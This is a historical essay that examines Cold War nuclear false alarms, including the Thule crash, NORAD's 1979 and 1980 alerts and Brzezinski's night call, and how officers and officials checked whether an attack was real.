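Sagan's argument depends on whether the crash could have caused a nuclear explosion. A weapon is *one-point safe* if setting off its conventional explosive at a single point cannot produce a significant nuclear explosion. D'Amario was sure his bombs met this standard, but Phillips says nobody could guarantee it at the time. The Air Force's publication on the accident, *Project Crested Ice*, states that nuclear weapons activate only after a prescribed sequence of actions.

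The record partly supports D'Amario's confidence. According to Department of Defense accident summaries, which run to 1980, no American accident had ever produced even a partial nuclear explosion. That makes such an explosion unlikely in any given crash, but SAC kept armed bombers near Thule for years, which raised the overall chance of one.

There is also a problem with the distance. The Office of Technology Assessment (1979), in *The Effects of Nuclear War*, calculated the blast from a one-megaton explosion at ground level. About seven miles away, the distance of the crash from the base, the extra air pressure is one pound per square inch. This breaks windows but leaves most buildings standing. The distance *R* at which a given pressure occurs grows with the cube root of the yield *Y*:

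*R* ∝ *Y*^(1/3)

For one kiloton, a thousandth of that yield, *R* falls to a tenth, or about 0.7 miles. A bomb that exploded by accident would probably have released much less energy than designed, because its conventional explosive would not have compressed the nuclear material evenly.

An accidental nuclear explosion where the bomber crashed, seven miles from the base, might have turned the bomb alarm red without destroying the base. Thule's staff could have reported by radio that they were alive, unless the electromagnetic pulse had disabled their equipment. Phillips thinks that even at that distance all the links would have been consistent with a successful attack. That is possible, but the argument is much stronger for a crash close to the base, which was a real risk because the empty bomber flew over the base before it hit the ice.

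Officers could also have checked whether the Alaskan and English radars had detected any missiles. More explosions would probably have followed if this had been the start of a general attack. Staff at SAC headquarters knew that SAC kept a nuclear-armed bomber near Thule, so one of them might well have thought of an accident.

The White House was less able to do so. According to Phillips, the map of bomber routes that the President had approved showed no flight near Thule, and SAC had apparently changed the route without telling the White House. The President's advisers could have used that map to rule out the correct explanation. The Danish government, which was responsible for Greenland, had not received notice of these flights either. Kristensen says American officials claimed after the crash that the bomber had only diverted to Thule.

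Officials knew of the general danger. A report quoted by the National Security Archive warned that an accidental nuclear explosion "might be mistaken for the opening round of an unannounced nuclear war". Sagan goes further by identifying a safeguard that could have caused this mistake and disabled one of the means of correcting it. His argument does not show that the United States would have retaliated over a single explosion in Greenland.

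SAC removed nuclear weapons from its airborne alert aircraft the day after the crash. *Close Calls with Nuclear Weapons* treats this as the end of airborne alert. But Kristensen found that SAC briefed a Danish military liaison officer on a Thule monitoring mission as late as December 1969. By then the aircraft carried no nuclear weapons, and its route avoided Greenland's airspace. Monitoring Thule evidently didn't require bombs on board, and an unarmed aircraft could not have caused the accident Sagan worried about.

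### The story that the bomb alarm went off

In 2002, Wentworth told a story on a Cold War history website that the crash did trigger a false detonation report. He had heard it from a friend, Gary Moore, who worked in the building where Thule's undersea cable came ashore. Moore, who had died by then, said the bomber hit the bomb alarm's cable. SAC then supposedly thought for some time that a nuclear bomb had destroyed the base.

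Wentworth offers no document for this. Moore said he had recorded officers discussing how to coordinate their accounts but erased the tapes after a friend warned him. He also claimed that searchers found the body of an unauthorised seventh person, although the crew officially numbered seven, of whom six survived.

The technical part is also doubtful, because a broken cable should have turned the bomb alarm yellow, not red. A circuit fault could have produced a red light, as one did in the 1965 blackout. The story is therefore possible, but it is second-hand and poorly supported, and should not count as evidence that Sagan's scenario partly came true.

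### British observers and submarine captains

Britain planned to use a large number of observers to confirm nuclear explosions. The Royal Observer Corps, a uniformed force made up mostly of civilian volunteers, staffed small underground posts across the country until 1991. Some of its control centres had an automatic detector called AWDREY (Atomic Weapons Detection, Recognition and Estimation of Yield), which responded to the flash of an explosion and estimated the explosion's size. Observers at the posts could then confirm the reading.

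Each post had a blast pressure gauge and a pinhole camera with holes facing four directions. The light of a nuclear fireball would burn a spot on the photographic paper inside the camera, and an observer could work out the fireball's direction and height from the spot's position. Someone had to climb out of the post after the blast to fetch the paper. The observers then telephoned their readings to the control centre, where staff plotted the directions from several posts on a map and located the explosion where the lines crossed.

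Lightning or an electrical fault might have triggered a false reading from AWDREY, but neither would have raised the pressure at several posts and left marks on their papers that pointed to the same place. The observers also had no nuclear weapons, so an accident at a post could not have looked like an attack. But many of them depended on telephone lines, which an attack could cut.

The posts could confirm an explosion only after its blast wave reached them. The delay mattered little because the Corps existed mainly to help warn people about fallout, not to advise on whether to launch missiles before they were destroyed. Surviving posts, instruments and training manuals show how the procedure worked, but the Corps tested it only in exercises.

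The captain of a British missile submarine reportedly has a much less direct check. The historian Peter Hennessy writes in *The Secret State* (2002) that a captain who had lost contact with London would, among other tests, find out whether BBC Radio 4 was still broadcasting. If the tests indicated that the British state no longer existed, he would open a sealed letter from the Prime Minister with instructions on whether to retaliate.

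The government has not published this procedure, so the claim about the BBC rests on Hennessy's reporting. Listening for the BBC is plausible as one test among several. A submarine can listen without giving away its position, whereas calling to ask what has happened could reveal it. A familiar live programme would also be good evidence that at least some of the country was functioning normally.

Silence would be much weaker evidence, because a transmitter or the submarine's own receiver could have failed. But the captain could keep listening for hours or days. He would not have to launch his missiles quickly to save them, because an enemy would have trouble finding the submarine.

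### Ellsberg's Pacific airfields

Pilots at exposed airfields in the western Pacific had far less time. Daniel Ellsberg studied nuclear command there around 1960 as an analyst at the RAND Corporation. In *The Doomsday Machine* (2017), he recalls visiting Kunsan in South Korea, where fighter-bombers stood ready with nuclear weapons. Radio contact with higher headquarters often failed. The officer in charge told Ellsberg that he had no authority to launch the aircraft on his own but would do so if he believed his base was in danger.

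The pilots were to fly to a meeting point and turn back unless they received an order to attack. When Ellsberg asked whether they would turn back without one, the officer thought most of them would.

Ellsberg worried about an accident during a hurried take-off. If one aircraft crashed and its bomb exploded, the pilots already in the air might see a flash behind them and then hear nothing more from the base. They could take the flash and the silence as proof that war had begun. In Sagan's similar scenario at Thule, one accident could also have caused both the explosion and the silence. But SAC headquarters could have consulted other sensors and command posts, while the pilots, who would have been carrying nuclear weapons themselves, would have had only what they could see and a silent radio.

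Declassified documents show that President Eisenhower had authorised some senior commanders to use nuclear weapons in certain emergencies if they could not reach him, but they don't confirm what the officer at Kunsan said or how his pilots would have behaved. Ellsberg had copied many papers on nuclear planning, but he lost them when a storm hit the rubbish dump where his brother had hidden them. His account of the conversation therefore rests largely on memory.

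## How warning officers judge a missile alarm

The officers who judged missile alarms in Colorado, Nebraska and Washington had satellites, several kinds of radar and telephone lines to one another, while Ellsberg's pilots would have had to interpret a flash and a silent radio by themselves. Hart and Goldwater described in 1980 how these officers compared their evidence, including when the equipment was wrong.

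### From the satellites to the command posts

If the Soviet Union had fired missiles from its silos and submarines at the same moment in 1980, the infrared satellites would have detected both groups shortly after launch, and the system would have compared the heat of their motors with that of earlier Soviet launches. Within minutes, the Pave Paws radars on the east and west coasts would have picked up the submarine missiles; two older radars in Florida covered the Gulf of Mexico. The northern BMEWS radars would have detected the land-based missiles several minutes later, and another radar, PARCS, would have tracked them towards the end of their flight.

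The officers would then have had the two kinds of evidence that dual phenomenology requires, infrared and radar. Together, these help rule out a large fire, which can look like rocket exhaust to an infrared sensor but doesn't reflect radar pulses from high above the Earth, and space debris, which reflects radar pulses but has no burning motor.

For missiles from Soviet silos, BMEWS could provide the second kind of evidence only ten to fifteen minutes after the satellites detected the launch. Until then, a clear BMEWS screen would not have helped NORAD judge whether the satellites were right.

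A clear screen could also mean a broken line. To rule that out, NORAD sent the other three command posts a continuous stream of filler messages, much as each bomb alarm sensor sent a constant tone. As long as the messages kept arriving, the officers knew the line worked. Each filler message had the same format as an attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go.

For submarine missiles, the other posts could compare two displays, one computed from the sensors' own data and one that came from NORAD.

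### Three conferences

The officers discussed doubtful detections by telephone. The NMCC, the Pentagon's command centre, opened a *missile display conference* with the duty officers at the other posts. Meanwhile, NORAD's command director called sensor sites around the world to find out whether the launch was a valid threat, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Defensive Watch* (1985). He then told everyone on the line whether it threatened North America. The conference ended when NORAD's commander decided whether the data showed a threat.

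If he thought a threat was possible, the next step was a *threat assessment conference*. This brought in more senior people, such as the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who could direct the first measures to protect the forces. A *missile attack conference* would have brought in the President.

Hart and Goldwater give these counts for the eighteen months to the end of June 1980:

| Conference | 1979 | January to June 1980 | Total |
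| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Missile display, routine | 1,544 | 2,159 | 3,703 |
| Missile display, possible threat to North America | 78 | 69 | 147 |
| Threat assessment | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Missile attack | 0 | 0 | 0 |

On average, warning officers held about seven display conferences a day, and a possible threat to North America came up about every four days. Some routine conferences took place only because someone was moving or adjusting a sensor, which could make it produce odd data. The monthly rate of routine conferences nearly tripled between 1979 and the first half of 1980, and the senators do not explain why.

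*NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by Congress's auditor, the General Accounting Office (GAO), counts a fifth threat assessment conference on 6 June 1980. But *3/6 June False Indications* (Budura, 1980), a NORAD staff paper written that July, records only a missile display conference for that day, so the senators' figure of four is probably right.

Warning officers had constant practice in judging things the sensors had really detected, but much less with faults in the computers and communications lines. NORAD spokesmen thought such a fault might send out false information two or three times a year, but nobody had kept a record before June 1980.

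### What NORAD's confidence meant

NORAD reported two judgements about a warning. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *NORAD False Events* (1980), a set of memos on two mishaps during tests, distinguishes "system confidence" from NORAD's assessment. As the names suggest, the first concerns whether the warning system is working properly and the second whether North America is under attack.

An officer needs to judge both whether the equipment is working and whether an attack is under way, because the answers can differ. If a satellite correctly detects a Soviet training launch, the officer should have high confidence in the equipment, but there is no attack. If a computer falsely reports 200 missiles, NORAD should have little confidence in the computer, but the false report alone doesn't prove that no attack is coming.

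The declassified memos omit the assessment levels that NORAD gave in those two cases, but other records from the period mention medium and high levels. Rules from 1977 required the officers to move immediately from a threat assessment conference to a missile attack conference if NORAD's assessment was medium or high.

### Real objects and signals that were not missiles

On 5 October 1960 NORAD's warning system indicated a massive Soviet missile attack, with a certainty of 99.9 percent. The BMEWS radar at Thule had detected the rising moon. Nobody had thought about the moon when specifying how the system should behave (Borning, *Computer System Reliability and Nuclear War*, 1987).

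It may seem odd that a radar could confuse the moon with a missile a few thousand kilometres away. A radar measures distance by timing an echo. If the echo returns after *t* seconds and *c* is the speed of light, the distance is

*d* = *c* × *t* / 2

A radar echo from the moon takes about 2.6 seconds to return, and by then the radar has usually sent out many more pulses. If its computer assumes that every echo comes from the latest pulse, it calculates far too short a distance. With a pulse every 0.04 seconds, for example, it would place every object, including the moon, within 6,000 km.

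The figure of 99.9 percent was therefore worth very little, because the computer could compare only the explanations its designers had included, and they had left out the correct one.

The officers in 1960 had no infrared satellite data to check the radar against. The National Security Archive says they quickly realized the report was false, but it doesn't explain how they knew. In a widely repeated account, Air Marshal Roy Slemon, the Canadian deputy commander of NORAD, asked where the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev was. Khrushchev was at the United Nations in New York. If that is what happened, Slemon dismissed the alarm mainly because the Soviet Union was unlikely to attack a country its leader was visiting.

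On 23 May 1967, all three BMEWS radar sites appeared to be jammed, which an enemy might well do to hide an attack, and the Air Force began preparing aircraft. Solar forecasters working for NORAD reported that a very large flare had just erupted on the sun. All three radars were in sunlight, so the sun's radio waves could reach them, and the interference faded as those waves weakened. The space physicist Delores Knipp and colleagues reconstructed the episode in 2016.

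The forecasters gave NORAD evidence that didn't come from the radars. This evidence also explained why three sites thousands of kilometres apart had trouble at the same moment, which would otherwise have looked like coordinated jamming. A few years earlier, NORAD would have had no solar forecasters to ask.

On 3 October 1979 a radar at Mount Hebo, Oregon, used to detect submarine-launched missiles, picked up an old rocket body that was in a low orbit and close to falling back to Earth. The system reported a false launch and a false impact point, which led to the first of the four threat assessment conferences. Radar operators had made much the same mistake in October 1962, when they twice mistook satellites for missiles from Cuba.

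Hart and Goldwater do not say how the officers recognised the rocket body. The obvious check would have been NORAD's catalogue of objects in orbit, but GAO found that NORAD's computers were too weak to track most of the more than 4,000 objects as accurately as planned. The path of an object about to fall is also harder to predict than most, because the upper atmosphere slows the object unevenly.

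The conference of March 1980 began after the Soviet Union launched four missiles from near the Kuril Islands, north of Japan, as part of troop training. NORAD's computers drew a *threat fan* for each missile, showing where it might land. One fan included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon.

William Odom, a military assistant in the White House, joined the call within a minute. In *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning* (1980), he reported that the conference ended after five minutes, when NORAD established that the missiles would land in Kamchatka, on the Soviet Pacific coast. He mentions two missiles, not four. He thought the duty officers might have managed without the conference, but he had heard enough to consider it prudent.

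The officers in this case needed more tracking data. Kamchatka lies north-east of the Kurils, roughly on the way to Alaska, so they could not tell a training shot from an attack by its direction. They could tell by its speed, but only after the motor had stopped burning. Waiting was reasonable because there were so few missiles. Even so, SAC had changed its readiness two minutes before the conference began. The President's airborne command post, a converted airliner at Andrews Air Force Base near Washington, was already rolling when the conference started.

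### The simulated attack of 9 November 1979

Shortly before 9 a.m. on 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD and at both national command centres showed a huge Soviet attack. In *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age*, Forden describes it as a strike aimed at the American command system and nuclear forces, the kind of attack the officers had most reason to fear. More than 200 of the missiles on NORAD's display came from submarines, so some would have been only minutes away.

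The attack was a simulation for testing the warning system. According to many accounts, including Forden's, someone put a training tape into the wrong computer. The National Security Archive says there was no wrong tape, and that test software somehow passed its simulated attack to the live display. After four months of investigation, Hartinger (1980), NORAD's commander, told the Air Force's chief of staff that his engineers could not reproduce the failure. He left open whether a person, a computer or both had caused it.

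*NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, 1979) forwarded, within two weeks of the alarm, a memo for Carter in which Harold Brown, the Secretary of Defense, described the officers' response. In less than a minute, officers at SAC and the NMCC noticed that the data coming directly from the sensors did not match NORAD's display. NORAD's staff could not tell immediately that the attack was false, but they began to find contradictions after about a minute. The satellites and their links were working normally and had detected no launches, and the radars had not detected any of the submarine missiles.

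According to Forden, the officers reviewed the satellites' raw data and checked with the radar sites. The conference dismissed the warning less than six minutes after the first alarm.

Dual phenomenology, the rule that two kinds of sensor must confirm an attack, would not have helped an officer who looked only at NORAD's display. According to Smith's Air Force article, *Test Control Flight keeps defense exercises from becoming reality*, the simulation imitated messages from both radars and satellites, so the two appeared to confirm each other on that screen. The rule protects against an object or signal that deceives one type of sensor, but not against a fault in the computer that combines the sensors' data, unless an officer can also see the data before they reach that computer. SAC and the NMCC had direct lines that made this possible.

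At least ten fighters took off before the officers had dismissed the warning, as did the President's airborne command post, without the President aboard. Brown treated both launches as mistakes. He told Carter that nobody had activated any nuclear-armed aircraft or ordered a higher alert for any nuclear forces.

Later accounts are more dramatic. David Wright (2015), in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, writes that bomber crews went to their planes. Smith claims that officers notified the President and that American and Soviet nuclear forces began to prepare. Brown had an interest in reassuring President Carter, but his account is more credible on these points because he was writing to Carter, who would certainly have known whether anyone had notified him. Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, reportedly did receive a telephone call. Forden's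 statement that Minuteman launch crews received a preliminary warning may also be true, because a crew can receive a warning without an order to raise its alert.

### Did NORAD conclude that an attack was under way?

Sources also disagree about the timing, and one differs on what NORAD decided. According to the Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979*, the test data ran for three minutes, and NORAD took eight minutes to assess that "no strategic attack was underway". A National Security Archive headline on documents released later also gives eight minutes, with 1,400 missiles on the screens, but according to that headline NORAD concluded that an "Attack Was Underway".

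The headline is probably wrong, perhaps because someone left out the word "no". If NORAD had concluded that an attack was under way, the 1977 rules would have required a missile attack conference immediately. Hart and Goldwater established that no such conference had ever taken place. NORAD officers who briefed Senator Hart after the alarm told him that almost from the start they had seen "a very high probability" that the warning was false.

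That leaves the smaller difference between Brown's six minutes and the Foundation's eight. Both could be right if the conference dismissed the warning first and NORAD gave its formal assessment a couple of minutes later.

### Two more tests that went wrong

Test data got into the live system twice more in March 1980. On the 5th, during a trial of a new Pave Paws radar, a computer matched a simulated target with a real one and reported it to NORAD. On the 6th, someone at a satellite ground station in Australia set a switch to the wrong position and sent test data out as real. The Joint Chiefs of Staff blamed the operator there, but according to a Pentagon memo in the same file, the person in the United States who gave the instruction was at fault.

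No forces reacted on either day. A NORAD general was watching both tests. Everyone involved in the second test had received 72 hours' notice, and they were all on the same telephone line when it went wrong. The officers hardly had to analyse the data, because they already knew a test was in progress. In November the officers had apparently had no such notice. When Brown described the remedies to Carter, he promised that nobody would again connect the test computer to the main system without warning everyone concerned.

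### The faulty chip of June 1980

The next false alarm came from NORAD's communications equipment. On 28 May 1980, screens at SAC and the alternate command centre showed different numbers of missiles at different times, while those at NORAD and the NMCC showed none. Budura calls this a small version of what happened on 3 June. Engineers had begun to analyse it but had not found the cause by then.

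At about 2:26 a.m. Washington time on 3 June, SAC's display showed two submarine missiles heading for the United States. Eighteen seconds later it showed more. SAC's officers called NORAD, whose staff said they had no sign of a launch. SAC's duty controller had instructions to alert the bombers and tankers on any indication of attack, and he sent the crews to start their engines. The display then cleared, and the crews shut the engines down but stayed in their aircraft.

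After a short time, SAC's screen showed land-based Soviet missiles. Then the NMCC's screen showed submarine-launched missiles. The NMCC's duty officer convened a missile display conference, and all four command posts became convinced that the data were false, on three grounds of unequal strength.

The best evidence that the alarm was false was that the sensors had detected nothing. SAC and the NMCC could see this on displays that received data directly from the sensors. Every false missile report had come over the line from NORAD.

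The officers also noticed that the apparent attack made no sense. Forden describes displays that went from two missiles to none and then to 200. An enemy would be unlikely to attack like that, but this judgment depends on how well the officers understand the enemy. A real attack could look strange if some of the missiles failed or if the attacker wanted to cause confusion.

Finally, the command posts were receiving different numbers. NORAD was supposed to send them all the same warning, so the mismatch suggested a transmission fault. But the mismatch did not rule out an attack, because the same fault could have garbled a genuine warning.

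In November 1979 the officers could use only the first of these grounds. The simulation was designed to resemble a coherent attack, and all the command posts had received it. If the direct sensor lines had failed that morning, the officers would have had much more trouble dismissing the alarm.

The NMCC's duty officer then convened a threat assessment conference, even though everyone had agreed that the data were false. Hart and Goldwater explain that he wanted to end the incident and make sure everybody knew there was no threat. But the conference set off its usual protective measures, so the Pacific Command's airborne command post took off after the all-clear and stayed in the air for several hours. According to Budura, Atlantic Command headquarters also incorrectly reported signs of submarine missiles. Borning writes that the alert lasted three minutes and twelve seconds.

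The senators praised the officers but noticed "an air of confusion" among them after they decided that the data were wrong. The senators asked what would have happened if a real attack had followed the false one. Officers busy looking for a faulty computer might have mistaken the first real missiles for more false data. A checklist would help in an attack that planners had foreseen, but the senators doubted that anyone could write one for every situation.

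NORAD then kept its computers in the same configuration to try to reproduce the fault. The fault recurred at 3:38 p.m. on 6 June, and false warnings went out to SAC and the NMCC again. SAC's bomber crews started their engines a second time because nobody had yet changed the duty controller's instructions.

### Finding the chip

The fault was in a *multiplexer*, a device that put the results of NORAD's analysis into messages for the other command posts. A faulty 46-cent chip in it put the random 2s into the filler messages, so different posts received different numbers. NORAD's analysis was correct throughout, but NORAD had no display of what it was sending. When SAC called about the missiles, NORAD's officers could therefore see only their own clear screens.

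The evidence that the chip was at fault was good but incomplete. Several laboratories ruled out tarnish on its pins as the cause. Ford Aerospace, which had supplied much of the equipment, concluded that the chip itself was to blame. But in July Brown told Carter that NORAD could not make it fail again in tests. Carter put an exclamation mark beside that statement, according to the National Security Archive. Brown also warned him to expect another false alert some day from an unrelated fault.

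GAO blamed the design more than the chip, which seems fair. Chips sometimes fail, but the filler messages were so similar to attack warnings that a single wrong digit could turn one into the other, and the system used none of the standard methods for detecting such errors.

### Repairs to the equipment and the procedure

NORAD's engineers changed the filler messages to an ordinary communications test with no space for a number of missiles. They gave the officers a display of all outgoing messages and an alarm that would sound if the system sent a real attack message. They also wrote programs to trace each message through its preparation and confirm that the output matched the input.

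They also added a *cyclic redundancy check*. In simplified form, the sending computer treats the message as one long number, divides it by a fixed number and attaches the remainder. The receiving computer repeats the division. If the fixed number is 7, a message of 000 has a remainder of 0, but 200 has a remainder of 4. If a chip changes 000 to 200 on the way, the remainder no longer matches and the receiver can reject the message. The check doesn't help if the digits were already wrong when the sending computer calculated the remainder, so the tracing programs mattered too.

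The Air Force built a separate $16 million facility in Colorado Springs to keep tests away from the live system. NORAD had asked for an isolated test computer before the November alarm, but the request failed for lack of funds.

The most important change for the officers was that SAC's duty controller no longer had to alert the bombers at every indication of attack. Under most conditions, he first had to compare data directly from the sensors with the data from NORAD. The Joint Chiefs also told commanders twice that June not to move forces on computer-generated warnings unless direct sensor data confirmed them.

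Budura gives a slightly different version of SAC's rule. SAC would wait until it had direct data from the sensors or until NORAD reported a high enough system confidence, apparently medium or high. The second option mattered because the direct lines could fail and SAC had no direct data from the northern radars.

The new rule would have kept the bomber crews in their barracks on both days in June. In a real attack, it would cause a short delay when the bombers might have only minutes to escape. The controller already had both displays in front of him, so comparing them should take seconds. The delay would be longer if the displays differed and he had to find out which was right.

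The computers at NORAD and the other command posts could disagree even when nothing was broken. Bowsher (1985), then head of the GAO, testified in *Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment System* that they did not process data identically and could therefore reach different assessments from the same input. The Air Force had recognised this in 1980, but about half of the differences remained five years later. An officer who remembered the false alarms of June 1980 might take such a disagreement as a sign of another false alarm when the attack was real.

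Bowsher also told Congress that false events "have not stopped", although NORAD had dealt with the particular faults of 1979 and 1980.

### What is public about the procedure now

Much less is public about how officers judge an alarm today. The Defense Department's *Nuclear Matters Handbook*, a guide for general readers, describes a familiar sequence in which automated displays show an event, officers confirm it in voice conferences with the sensor sites, and NORAD's commander decides whether an attack is in progress. He still relies on both sensor data and his own judgement.

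The Air Force has been more open about keeping tests out of the live system. In 1980 it set up a unit for this, now called the Test Control Flight. Smith describes a staff of 18 at Cheyenne Mountain who prepare about 150 configurations a year for tests and exercises. At least six of them take part each time and keep all participants on one telephone call, as NORAD did in March 1980. The unit says none of its tests has caused an incident. That record is encouraging for tests, but it doesn't cover failed chips, falling rocket bodies or anything else outside an exercise.

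The Pentagon does not appear to publish recent counts like those in the Hart and Goldwater report. According to Borning, NORAD gave a researcher information on threat assessment conferences up to May 1983. Without later figures, outsiders cannot tell how often a doubtful detection now reaches senior officers, or how long those officers take to dismiss it.

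## Officials who checked before deciding

If the warning officers could not dismiss an alarm, it went to civilian officials and, in principle, to the President. Some of these officials worried about a real nuclear explosion that was not an attack, which the officers' procedures hardly covered.

Robert McNamara raised the risk of nuclear accidents at a meeting of State and Defense Department officials in January 1963, while arguing against giving commanders advance authority to use nuclear weapons. *The final switch* (Wellerstein, 2013) quotes the notes of the meeting, which the National Security Archive dates to the 26th. McNamara said the United States was spending millions of dollars to prevent an accidental missile launch and still could not rule one out. He thought the Soviet Union was probably spending less. He described two bomber crashes, in North Carolina and Texas, in which only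 chance had prevented a nuclear explosion, "literally the failure of two wires to cross".

These remarks imply that someone should find out what caused an explosion before retaliating, but in the passage Wellerstein quotes, McNamara doesn't say so or describe how anyone would do it. His position on advance authority would have had a similar effect, because a commander who saw a flash would have had to report it and wait for the President. But if the explosion had killed the President, the commander might have waited for an order that no one could give.

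### Goldsboro and the Bomarc fire

The North Carolina crash happened near Goldsboro on 24 January 1961, when a B-52 broke up in the air and released two hydrogen bombs. Each had an arming pin that had to be pulled out sideways, so a fall alone should not have removed it. But the bomb bay twisted and pulled the pin out of one bomb, which then went through the same steps as it would after a deliberate release. Its generator supplied power, its pressure switches and timer ran, and its parachute opened. When it hit the ground, a crush switch sent the signal to fire.

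One switch, which the crew controlled from the cockpit, was still set to safe. Engineers at Sandia, a nuclear weapons laboratory, said in an internal film that switches of this kind had moved by accident in about 30 incidents.

If that switch had moved too, the bomb would have exploded with a force of about four megatons. A reader asked Wellerstein whether people would have believed it was an accident. He replied that a single bomb on North Carolina, with no sign of an approaching bomber, would be an odd first strike. Another reader objected that when a leader is panicked and has little time, what the leader believes can matter more than what happened.

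Wellerstein's answer omits evidence on both sides. The B-52 was trying to reach Seymour Johnson Air Force Base, where SAC kept bombers, so a nearby explosion could have looked like an attack on a sensible target. But SAC knew that an armed bomber in the area was leaking fuel, which would have suggested an accident.

An official in Washington could probably also have asked someone at the base what had happened, provided the telephones still worked. The bombs fell roughly 12 miles away. A one-megaton explosion breaks windows at seven miles, so by the same scaling as at Thule, a four-megaton explosion would break them at 7 × 4^(1/3), or about 11 miles. Most of the base would have been standing.

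The Texas crash was probably the B-47 crash near Abilene in November 1958, according to the journalist Eric Schlosser. The bomb's conventional explosive detonated without causing a nuclear explosion.

On 7 June 1960 a Bomarc, an anti-aircraft missile with a nuclear warhead, caught fire at McGuire Air Force Base in New Jersey. The warhead burned and contaminated the site with plutonium, but it did not explode. In a list of accidents posted under Wellerstein's article, a reader writes that the missile "explodes". This is accurate if it refers to a burst tank in the missile, but badly misleading if taken to mean the warhead. An official who heard this in a hurried telephone call would have had to ask whether the tank or the warhead had exploded.

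In a popular version of the story, that confusion occurred, and the state police heard that an atomic warhead had gone off. No primary source seems to show that officials in Washington received such a report or how they checked it. So the fire is good evidence that a false detonation report could start with a person, but not that anyone above the base verified one.

How long an official can spend on such questions depends on what he would lose by waiting. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Philosophy of the Secretary of Defense on Nuclear War* (1966), a digest of McNamara's statements, describes his wish to depend less on forces that needed a "hair-trigger response" to survive. McNamara told Congress that year that more than half of American strategic forces would survive even if the Soviet Union aimed at them every missile it was expected to have in the 1970s. If he was right, the President could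 take time to investigate one unexplained explosion without risking the loss of most of those forces.

McNamara wanted to be able to spare Soviet cities if the Soviet Union spared American ones. But the officers who compiled the digest could not find an explanation of how anyone would tell an attack on military bases from an attack on cities. Many bases are close to cities, so even an accurate map of the explosions might not have shown which kind of attack it was.

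### Brzezinski's second and third calls

The best-known check by a civilian official was of a missile alarm. Robert Gates, a former National Security Council staff member and CIA director, describes it in his memoir *From the Shadows* (1996). He heard the story from Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser. The National Security Archive quotes the passage.

Odom, Brzezinski's military assistant, called him at three in the morning to say that the Soviet Union had launched some 250 missiles. Brzezinski knew that President Carter would have three to seven minutes to order retaliation. He said he would wait for another call confirming the launch and the targets before he woke Carter, and he told Odom to make sure that SAC was launching its bombers. Odom called back and said there were 2,200 missiles. A minute before Brzezinski planned to call Carter, Odom called a third time to say that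 other warning systems had detected no launches.

The second call made the error worse, though it seemed to provide the confirmation Brzezinski had asked for. Odom was apparently passing on a new number from the same faulty source, so the call added almost nothing to the evidence for an attack. The third call was useful because it relied on sensors that had not produced the alarm.

Brzezinski does not seem to have doubted the warning much. According to Gates, he was convinced that the United States had to hit back, and he did not wake his wife because he thought everyone would be dead within half an hour. He delayed calling Carter because he wanted the launch and the targets confirmed first. The delay kept a false alarm from reaching the President, but if the attack had been real, Carter would have lost those minutes. Brzezinski could have woken him at once and waited with him. That would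 have saved time, but it would have put a man just out of bed under enormous pressure over a computer fault.

### Which night was it?

The Archive dated the call to 9 November 1979 when it published the passage in 2012. But the simulated attack appeared on NORAD's screens shortly before 9 a.m. that day. Even if that was Washington time, Brzezinski is unlikely to have still been in bed.

Odom's papers add another possible date. According to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom’s “Chilling” Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022), he received a call at 4 a.m. on 3 October that year, but it was about a single missile. The false alarm of 3 June 1980 also came at night. None of the three dates fits everything in Gates's account.

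| Alarm | What fits | What does not fit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 October 1979 | about the right hour; Odom took a call | one missile, not hundreds; no exercise |
| 9 November 1979 | a massive attack; exercise data as the cause | the time of day |
| 3 June 1980 | about 2:26 a.m.; numbers that jumped; sensors that had detected nothing | a failed chip as the cause, not an exercise |

The nighttime telephone call seems most likely to have come in June 1980. The change from hundreds of missiles to thousands also resembles what SAC's officers saw then, but the match isn't exact. The chip inserted 2s into a three-digit count, so it could not have produced the 5 in 250 or a four-digit number. Gates's explanation, that someone had put exercise tapes into the computer, clearly fits the November alarm. Brzezinski may have merged the two alarms, or Gates may have attached the better-known November cause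 to a story about the June alarm.

The White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), a note written three days after the June alarm, refers to the conference call "in the early morning of June 3" and reports that the fault had just recurred. It does not mention Brzezinski nearly waking the President over the first alarm, but the note is so short that this omission is only weak evidence against his story.

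Brzezinski probably received an alarming call at night. The sequence of three calls, the numbers and the last-minute reprieve are much less certain, because they depend on Gates's memory of what Brzezinski remembered.

### Odom's four or five minutes

Odom's own call is better documented, because he described it to Brzezinski at the time. On 3 October 1979 the Pentagon's command centre told him that a warning radar had detected a missile launched from a submarine off Oregon. The radar had actually picked up the old rocket body described earlier. Odom called the experience "chilling" and said it had made him "wonder how to use the remaining four or five minutes".

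He could not have done much with them. By RAND's seven-minute estimate, Minuteman missiles could not have launched before the supposed missile landed, even if Carter had been awake and ready to decide. But as in the Florida alarm of 1962, only one impact was predicted, so waiting for it risked little. Odom would probably have been most useful helping to find the President and move him to safety in case more missiles followed.

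### Carter joins a rehearsal

Carter had practised for such a call. According to the National Security Archive (2024), on 6 October 1977 he became the first President to take part in a simulated missile attack conference, in an exercise called Ivory Item. Brzezinski's staff had found the White House emergency procedures "neglected, rusty, and out of date", and the Joint Chiefs doubted that the President and the Secretary of Defense could respond effectively to a surprise attack.

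Officials had tried the procedure among themselves since May. After one trial in June went badly, the Joint Staff recommended briefing Harold Brown, the Secretary of Defense, on the warning systems and the war plan. It expected the duty officer at the Pentagon's command centre to explain the procedure well but was less sure that he could answer questions about the consequences of an order.

The planners of Carter's exercise simulated an attack by land-based missiles rather than submarine-launched ones because, as the Deputy Secretary of Defense told Carter, this "would give time for dialogue". The dialogue was still difficult. David Aaron, Brzezinski's deputy, recalled that more than 20 people were on the line and that Carter had never met most of them. Carter asked how he could take advice from people when he didn't know who they were.

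That was a problem for verification as well as for advice. A President on such a call cannot see the radar screen, so he has to judge how far to trust the person describing it. If he does not recognise the person's name or voice, he cannot tell an experienced warning officer from an assistant. Brzezinski later told the Pentagon to keep the number of participants to a minimum.

Carter also found the decision handbook, the guide to his retaliatory options, too complicated, and asked for a shorter checklist. No President had ever told the staff who wrote the handbook what he wanted to see. They simplified the three possible responses to a surprise attack, at least two of which were major nuclear strikes.

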